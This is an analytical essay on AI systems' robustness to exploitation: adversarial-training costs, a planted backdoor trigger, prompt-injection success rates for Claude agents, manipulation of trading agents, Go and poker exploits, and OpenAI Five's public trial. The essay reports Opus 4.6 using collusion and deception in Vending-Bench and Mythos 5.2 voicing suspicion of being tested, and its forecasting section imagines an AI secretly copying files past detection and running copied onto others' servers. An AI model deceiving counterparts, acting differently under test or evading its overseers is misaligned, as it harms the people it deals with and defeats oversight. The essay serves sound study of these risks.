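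Attacking a larger model takes more computation partly because an attack has to run the model many times, and each run takes more computation. That part of the increase doesn't come from better judgement. The larger Pythia models also took more attempts to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers. A rival with a lot of computing power might be able to supply the extra computation without finding the attack any harder in other respects.

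The defender also needs to train a model only once to make it more robust in every use, whereas the attacker's strongest method in these experiments had to start afresh on each input. This favours the defender if the attacker needs thousands of successes, as a spammer would. It's less reassuring in a contest that a rival could win with a single success at the right moment.

Better defences could change the trend. Howe and colleagues mention more efficient ways of finding examples for adversarial training, and separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, which they didn't test. Attackers could improve their methods too.

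### What the defence costs as models grow

Canale's paper, from October 2026, used Howe and colleagues' public data to ask how the cost of making a model robust grows with its size. Canale registered the analysis in advance, before examining any outcome, which limits the freedom to choose whichever method gives the most striking answer. The cost follows a formula:

*B* = *aN*<sup>*α*</sup>

Here *B* is the computing power needed to reach a fixed safety target, *N* is the model's size and *a* is a constant. If the exponent *α* is below 1, *B* grows more slowly than *N*.

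The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% on the spam task, with accuracy on ordinary emails within two percentage points of its starting value. All 16 training runs, two at each of eight sizes, reached it. The estimate of *α* was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78.

The largest of these models had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest. An exponent of 0.60 means that making it robust took about 33 times as much compute (or between 12 and 95 times, using the ends of the interval). Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, took about 340 times as much. The compute used for the defence therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to about 0.03% for the largest.

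The result held when Canale changed the target attack success rate. The exponent was 0.58 with a target of 5% and 0.47 with a target of 20%. Estimates for the film review, password and word-length tasks ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, although the word-length estimate was too uncertain to meet the registered standard.

These models are very small by current standards. The largest had 2.6 billion parameters, while the biggest version of Qwen2.5, which is no longer a leading family, has 72 billion. The models also had to choose between only two answers. An agent that reads thousands of documents and takes hundreds of actions gives an adversary many more chances, and its developer can't always say what counts as a failure. Canale makes no claim about which trend holds for leading models.

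The training recipe also changed with size, which probably makes the exponent too low. To keep compute similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and they strengthened the training attacks more slowly for the small models. This may have made the small models seem to need more compute to protect than they did. Canale got an exponent of 0.25 for the four smallest sizes, which shared a recipe, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the changing recipe lowered the exponent.

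Results from small models may also understate how hard larger models are to repair. Suppose a model has two weaknesses. Repairing one takes 100 units of effort at any size, while repairing the other takes 1 unit at first and doubles whenever the model doubles in size. Over the first doubling the total rises only from 101 to 102, and a researcher might conclude that size hardly matters. After ten doublings the second weakness takes 1,024 units, which is most of the total. Canale proves that trends fitted to small models underestimate later growth whenever the total is a sum of parts that grow at different fixed rates. The spam results show signs of this kind of acceleration, but the evidence falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

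Attackers may gain faster than defenders even if defence keeps taking a smaller share of the budget. Canale held the strength of the attack fixed, but a real rival's budget would probably grow over the same years. The falling share shows only that a developer would have the budget to repeat the defence on a bigger model and withstand attacks of the same strength as before.

Robustness also depends on the right training. When the models trained only against the weakest attack, none of any size reduced the strongest attack's success rate to the 10% target, and the best results were still 15 to 35%.

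In another experiment, Canale planted a hidden fault in five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, that made them give a hostile reply whenever a particular trigger appeared. A defender who knew the trigger could remove the fault with 128 to 256 training examples. General safety training, done without knowledge of the trigger, failed to remove it from four of the five models. This suggests that some flaws are harder to find than to repair, though a deliberately planted fault may behave differently from one that arises by accident.

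### Agents that read hostile instructions

Leading models increasingly work as agents that browse the web, read email and operate software. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants hostile instructions in material an agent reads, hoping the agent will obey them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed results, many from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

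| Model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Strong attacks, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a computer through its screen, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
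| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

Only the last two rows come from the same test, so the table can't show how much the models improved over the whole period. On that test, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell by nearly two thirds in about two months.

An adversary who keeps trying does much better than one who tries once. A single attack on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time, while 100 attempts succeeded at least once in 63% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working, the second figure would have been 99%. The most likely explanation for the gap is that some situations are much easier to exploit than others, so the adversary succeeds early in the easy ones and keeps failing in the hard ones. A rival who could choose the situation would pick an easy one and might then succeed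 much more often than average.

The setting also makes a large difference. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but was much more vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an attacker that adapted its approach succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding test. In a web browser, professional testers hijacked the model about 31% of the time without safeguards. The two coding figures may reflect attacks of different strength, so they don't show that Opus 4.8 resists attacks less well than Opus 4.6 when coding.

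Browser agents' resistance to attack then seems to have improved sharply. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on an Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That result is for Anthropic's own software and may include safeguards that the 31% figure leaves out. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be a little over 2%, and a determined adversary wouldn't choose scenarios at random. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

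Part of the finished product's resistance comes from safeguards outside the model. In the coding test, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer, they reduced the rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. Which figure is relevant to a forecast depends on whether the AI still has its safeguards. A company's agent normally would, but an AI that had copied itself onto other people's servers might run without them.

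Rival companies' models have not all improved at the same pace. In the figures Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from any company other than Anthropic. The rate was 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of its successor. OpenAI's new generation barely improved on this test, while Anthropic's improved a lot. Anthropic published the comparison itself, which is a reason for some caution. But if better models resisted hijacking automatically, a gap of this size between leading companies would be surprising.

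### Hacking skill and resistance to hijacking

The same documents report how well some of these models find and exploit software flaws, so we can compare an offensive skill with robustness in one system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model, with looser restrictions on hacking and biology in Mythos. It reports that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking ability of any model the company had released and was also its most robust model so far on the external prompt injection benchmark.

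Both had improved together, but the card also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and cooperated more readily with human misuse. An adversary might therefore find Mythos 5.1 harder to hijack through a planted document but easier to deceive with a false claim of authority, and a single robustness score would not show this difference.

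Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, shows a similar pattern. The model did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every hacking evaluation in the card, and about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But according to the summary, it was also more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. When tested as an agent without its usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

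Earlier models didn't always become more robust to exploitation as they got better at hacking. A personal blog, cozypet, points out that Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 at offensive hacking but less robust to prompt injection when tested without safeguards. The blog says that Anthropic reported the decline in its summary.

The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, the restricted version of Mythos 5. Even so, attackers hijacked Opus 5 slightly less often, succeeding within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5. The gap may be too small to mean much, but at least in this case, more general ability didn't bring more robustness.

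The most recent figures for hacking skill come from the next generation of models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which models searched for 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards turned off, found 81.3%.

These scores matter for the race between attack and defence because either side can use a model that is good at finding flaws. Mozilla had spent the year repairing flaws that successive Claude models found in its Firefox browser. In a statement that Help Net Security reproduced, the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results on Mozilla's measures of discovery. Firefox had become more secure, but it still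 contained many flaws that the earlier searches had missed. If language models are like browsers in this respect, a model that survives today's tests may be much weaker against next year's adversaries. The analogy is imperfect, since developers can often correct a line of code directly but have to retrain a model.

Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that is more careful when it suspects a test could look more robust than it is. Tests can already overstate robustness because they include only the attacks testers think of.

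### Agents that buy and sell

In prompt injection tests, an attack usually counts as successful if the agent carries out a planted instruction. In trading, people can exploit an agent more subtly, by persuading it to accept a bad deal, and the loss can be measured in money.

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business, measures skill by profit. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 earned $8,017, compared with the previous best of $5,478. Its methods included price collusion, deception and false claims, so it made part of its money by exploiting others. Its earnings don't measure how much it would have lost to someone who had studied its habits.

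In Project Vend, a 2025 test, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. Most customers were Anthropic employees, and many enjoyed seeing what they could get the model to agree to. They talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold some items for less than it had paid. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

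In the most telling episode, the model recognised a weakness but failed to remove it. An employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, so the discount made little sense. The model agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

In a later phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave the shopkeeper better tools, and added a second agent as its manager. The shop then had far fewer weeks with a loss. But employees could still talk the agents into unwise deals, and when Wall Street Journal reporters hosted a version of the shop in their newsroom, it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The model, the tools and the management had all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the newer models alone. The newsroom results also suggest that the shop's service to its usual customers had improved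 faster than its resistance to exploitation.

Microsoft researchers studied how agents trade in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market they released in 2025. Some agents shopped for customers who wanted a meal or a home repair, and others represented the businesses selling these services. The researchers had some of the businesses try to manipulate the shoppers. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. Under the strongest attacks, GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulative sellers.

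GPT-4o was about a year older than Claude Sonnet 4, which fits the idea that newer models resist manipulation better. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the small models that failed, was newer than Claude Sonnet 4, so age can't be the whole explanation. Every model in the study, including those that resisted manipulation, also strongly favoured the first offer it received. The researchers estimated that this made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. A seller could exploit this preference without saying anything false, so a test only for deception would not have detected the weakness.

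## How much weight robustness should get in judging who would win

To predict whether a system will win its next contest, a forecaster needs to know how often it beats ordinary opponents, how often it beats opponents who have found a way to exploit it, and how likely the next opponent is to have an exploit that works. The simple model below combines these numbers. The model and its figures for two systems are invented for illustration.

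### A simple model

Call the chance that the opponent has a working exploit *q*. Then:

chance of winning = (1 − *q*) × ordinary win rate + *q* × win rate when exploited

System A wins 99% of ordinary contests but only 3% when exploited, roughly KataGo's win rate against a program trained to beat it. System B wins 90% of ordinary contests and 70% when exploited.

| Chance of a working exploit (*q*) | A wins | B wins |
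|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 90% |
| 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 12% | 87% | 88% |
| 25% | 75% | 85% |
| 50% | 51% | 80% |

B becomes the better bet once *q* passes about 12%. A leads by 9 points when nobody has an exploit, and B leads by 67 points when somebody does. The break-even point is A's lead divided by the sum of the two leads, 9 ÷ (9 + 67), or 11.8%.

In the model, the weight robustness deserves relative to skill also depends on *q*. When *q* is 12%, adding one point to a system's ordinary win rate helps it as much as adding about seven points to its win rate when exploited. At 50% the two count equally, and above that robustness counts for more. Giving robustness a fixed weight therefore means making an assumption about the opponent.

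The poker programs that Lisý and Bowling attacked had a much lower break-even point. Under attack, Slumbot lost about 700 units a hand more than Act1, but in ordinary play it led Act1 by less than 24 units. Act1 would have been the better bet once the chance of meeting such an attacker reached about 3%, if not sooner. That figure is rough because both measured losses are minimums. Still, when rivals are nearly equal in skill, even a small chance of exploitation can decide which is the better bet.

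Using the same *q* for both systems is a simplification that probably favours A. A robust system usually loses less when exploited, and it may also take longer to exploit. If the opponent had a 12% chance of finding an exploit against A but only 4% against B, B would win 89% of the time and A 87%.

### Ten wins in a row

Some plans fail if any one step fails. For example, an AI that secretly copies files over ten nights has to avoid detection every night. Suppose A or B needs ten wins in a row and *q* is 12%, which makes them almost equally likely to win a single contest.

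If the system faces a different opponent each time, and each has its own 12% chance of having an exploit, its chances of success multiply. A succeeds 26% of the time (0.875<sup>10</sup>) and B 27% (0.876<sup>10</sup>).

Now suppose the system faces the same opponent in all ten contests, and this opponent has a 12% chance of holding an exploit that works throughout and an 88% chance of never having one. Then:

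A: 0.88 × 0.99<sup>10</sup> + 0.12 × 0.03<sup>10</sup> = 80%

B: 0.88 × 0.90<sup>10</sup> + 0.12 × 0.70<sup>10</sup> = 31%

Each system still wins nearly nine out of ten contests on average. But most of A's losses now come in the 12% of cases where it loses almost every contest. In the other 88%, it has a very good chance of winning ten in a row. B loses one contest in ten even when nobody exploits it, so it rarely wins ten in a row. B would be the better choice only if *q* were above 95%.

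The result reverses if the system can survive some losses. If it needs only six wins out of ten against the opponent that has either a lasting exploit or none, B succeeds 98% of the time and A 88%, because B usually wins most of its contests even when exploited. A forecaster therefore has to ask how many losses the system can survive and whether an exploit that works once will keep working.

An opponent might also discover a lasting exploit partway through a series of contests. If it has a 2% chance of doing so before each contest, *q* starts at 2%, passes 12% by the seventh contest and reaches 64% by the fiftieth. A would be the better bet for the first six contests and B for every contest after that, so early wins can be a poor guide to later results in a long rivalry.

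### OpenAI Five's public trial

A very high win rate can hide repeated defeats, as it did for the program OpenAI Five. In April 2019 it beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI (2019) then invited the public to play against it for four days, to find out how far people could exploit it or otherwise reliably beat it.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 99.0%.

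Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human victories. One team won ten of them, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes those wins as a streak and says the players avoided fights between whole teams and attacked along separate paths. They also used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to damage buildings and escape. Berner and colleagues say the program relied heavily on large group battles, so the team was avoiding the part of the game where OpenAI Five was strongest.

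If every game had carried the same 0.6% risk of defeat, ten wins in a row by one team would have been practically impossible. The team used the same tactics repeatedly, and the world champions had lost both their games, which suggests that the team had found a real weakness. Its success may also have been partly due to unusually good players. The 99.4% win rate would have been a very poor predictor of the team's next game.

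GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. This is weak evidence that they had all learned how to beat the program, because choosing teams that won guarantees a high figure, even if most of them won by luck. The ten wins by a single team are much better evidence that that team had learned how.

OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, drew a more favourable conclusion, saying that players had catalogued every weakness and that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against bots with hand-written rules. The results partly support him. Most of the 115 players who beat OpenAI Five held the game's highest rank, whereas amateurs have beaten strong Go programs. An exploit that only experts can carry out is less of a weakness, but a government or large company could hire them.

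The trial also covered only human opponents. OpenAI later trained a second version with about a fifth of the resources, and that version won more than 98% of its games against the original. It may have exploited the original's weaknesses or just played better. Either way, the original's 99.4% win rate against people would have been a poor guide to how it would do against another program.

### What makes a working exploit likely

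Access to a copy of the target AI makes the largest difference, since it lets an adversary experiment without risking a real defeat. The Go researchers could query KataGo but couldn't read its weights. Even so, training the first adversary in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* took only about 20 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

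A rival that can only watch a system's ordinary contests may learn to exploit it much more slowly than one that can put it in unusual situations. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, recorded how poker programs played and then calculated strategies to exploit them. They usually recorded 5 million hands, although 1 million could be enough for a reasonable counter-strategy. The records were most useful when the target played against a trivial strategy that called or raised at random, because this led it into a wide range of situations. When the target played itself or a very strong program, they needed considerably more hands.

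The number of people trying to find an exploit also matters. Before OpenAI's trial, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan predicted in *OpenAI Finals* (2019) that somebody would find a trick the program couldn't handle, and that the number of challengers would matter more than their skill. He pointed out that an earlier program for one-against-one games had beaten several professionals, then lost to trick strategies when the public could play it. If each of the 3,193 teams had a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit, there was a 96% chance that at least one would.

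That figure is the chance that someone has an exploit. The chance that a particular opponent has it would still be only 0.1%, unless whoever found it shared it. Dota players did use Reddit and Discord to share what they learned. A rival preparing for a real conflict would probably keep an exploit secret until it needed it, so a lack of public exploits is weak evidence that *q* is low.

Secrecy can protect the system too, if opponents can't tell which program they are facing or have never seen it act. Speed can also protect it, because opponents have less time to prepare. In OpenAI's trial, humans first won after about six hours and 459 games. If the contest had ended after an hour, the program would have had a perfect record. But its opponents could study only what they saw in play. Rivals who had obtained a copy in advance would not have needed those six hours of the contest to find a way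 to beat it.

An exploit that works on several systems lets an adversary practise on one and attack another. The attack on KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. In poker, Johanson and colleagues compared two programs, S1239 and S1399, that differed only in how long their makers had run the same calculation. A strategy designed to exploit S1239 won 106 units a hand against it, where a unit is a thousandth of the fixed bet in the first two rounds. A strategy designed to exploit S1399 won 75 units a hand against S1239, about 30% less. Changing a system slightly can therefore reduce what an old exploit gains without stopping it from working.

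### What a loss costs

The model counts every loss as equally bad, but some weaknesses are too small to decide a contest. Johanson and colleagues note that a poker player who is 10 units a hand better than another would need more than a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. An exploit that gained only 10 units a hand would rarely decide an evening's game, but it could ruin a system that played for years without detecting it.

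If developers need only one success to shut an AI down permanently, an exploit that works once is enough. But an AI with copies on many computers might survive losing one of them, and its developers would need an exploit that kept working or worked on every copy at once.

How quickly a system can repair itself matters only if it survives the first loss. Suppose an opponent has an exploit that keeps working against system A, so that A would win an average of 0.3 out of ten contests. If A could remove the flaw after its first defeat, it would win about nine. But if A's plan required winning all ten, the repair would come too late to help.

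WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off OpenAI Five's learning during the trial. The system therefore couldn't correct its weaknesses, and every team faced the same version and could repeat whatever had worked against it. During development, OpenAI had changed the program or its training about once every two weeks, so a longer trial with normal updates might have gone differently.

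The Go attacks show that a repair can make exploits take more compute to find without removing all of them. The adversary trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute won by tricking the program into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers stopped this with a simple rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The repaired version was nearly as strong, winning 46% of its games against the original. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired version, and it found the weakness involving rings of stones. The new attack took up to 14% of KataGo's training compute, perhaps a hundred times as much as the first, though part of the increase came from training against versions that looked ahead.

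### Trading gains for safety

Poker researchers faced a similar weighting problem in deciding how a program should play. A best response to the expected opponent can lose heavily to other opponents, while perfect play may win little from a weak one. Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called a restricted Nash response.

The program starts with a model of how its opponent plays. It assumes that the opponent will follow the model with probability *p*, and otherwise will do whatever hurts the program most. The program then looks for the strategy that maximises:

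*p* × average gain against the expected opponent + (1 − *p*) × average gain against the worst opponent

This weighting is the same as in the model above, with *p* in place of 1 − *q*, except that the worst opponent always makes the best possible reply, whereas a real adversary might do less damage.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the compromise works. Suppose the expected opponent plays like the population in the earlier example, which favoured scissors. Always playing rock gains 0.40 a game against this opponent but can lose a full point a game to another. If *p* is 75%, the restricted Nash response is to play rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third. This cuts the expected gain by a third, to 0.27 a game, and the worst-case average loss by two thirds, to 0.33.

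A cruder compromise is to play rock two thirds of the time and choose at random the rest of the time. This also gains 0.27 but can lose 0.67, twice as much as the restricted Nash response. The restricted Nash response is better because it plays scissors, which protects against paper, and never wastes a turn on paper. Johanson and colleagues proved that, in general, no strategy gains more against the expected opponent than a restricted Nash response does without being more exploitable.

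The right strategy also depends on how confident the player is. In this example, if *p* is below about 56%, the player should ignore the model and choose all three moves equally often. If *p* is above about 83%, the player should always play rock. A small change in confidence can therefore leave the decision unchanged or change it completely.

To apply the method to two-player limit hold'em, the researchers modified the game so that a random event at the start of each hand decides whether the opponent must follow the model or can play freely. The program doesn't see the result, so it has to find a strategy that does well in both cases. Solving a simplified version of this game took less than a day on one processor. The researchers then compared strategies designed to beat A60, an easily exploited program, by testing each against eight programs in total.

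| Strategy | Result against A60 | Worst result against the others | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | −45 | +78 |
| Approximately perfect play | +93 | 0 | +56 |

The best response won by far the most from A60 but lost to every other program. The restricted Nash response won much less from A60, though still six times as much as the near-perfect strategy, and had the best average of the three. That average depends on which programs the researchers chose, and without A60 the near-perfect strategy would have had the best average.

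In a harder test, the researchers built players that could switch between four prepared counter-strategies during a match, and tried them against two programs that had not been used to prepare those strategies. The player that used restricted Nash responses beat these programs by more than approximately perfect play did, while the one that used best responses did poorly.

These results support giving the worst case some weight even when the expected opponent seems well understood. They don't determine how much, because somebody still has to choose *p*. Johanson and colleagues chose it so that each strategy's exploitability was about 100 units a hand in their simplified game. A forecaster could similarly decide how large a loss would be tolerable and then check which systems stay within it.

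### Three ways to record KataGo's weakness

A list of abilities could record robustness in its own row, as a second figure beside each skill, or as a discount on the estimated chance of winning. The table shows how each option would look for the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The discount assumes KataGo would win 99% of games against a professional without an exploit and 3% against one with an exploit. The 99% figure is a guess, although an older program that KataGo has beaten won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

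| Format | KataGo's entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate row | Robustness to exploitation: low | The weakness, the adversary and the skill affected |
| Second figure | Go: stronger than the best human players; wins under 3% of games against a program trained to exploit it | The chance that a given opponent has an exploit |
| Discounted estimate | Beats a professional 98% of the time if *q* is 1%, and 13% if *q* is 90% | The reasons for *q*, and whether losses would come together |

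A separate row for robustness would do little harm for KataGo, which has only one skill. But for a system that can hack, persuade and plan, a robustness rating of "low" might mean that it is easy to exploit in all of these or in only one. Readers might also add robustness to the other abilities, and so judge a feeble but unexploitable system to be more powerful than it is.

For KataGo, the second figure, 3%, would come with a note that the adversary could query the program freely and used up to 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training did. Without the note, a reader might take the 3% as a prediction of results against any determined opponent. The figure covers only the exploits that people have found.

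The discounted estimate best indicates who would win, but it goes out of date fastest. Before the researchers published the attack, a *q* of 1% would have been reasonable for almost any professional. That figure would be far too low for a professional who has since spent a month practising the attack. A single estimate can also make very different systems look alike. At a *q* of 12%, systems A and B have nearly the same chance of winning one contest, but A can have an 80% chance of winning ten in a row and B only 31%.

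The second figure is the most useful for a general list, because the compiler can't know who the opponent will be. Each forecaster can choose a value of *q* for a particular contest and calculate the discount. The forecaster should publish that value with the estimate, since people who agree about KataGo's play may still disagree about who has learned to beat it.
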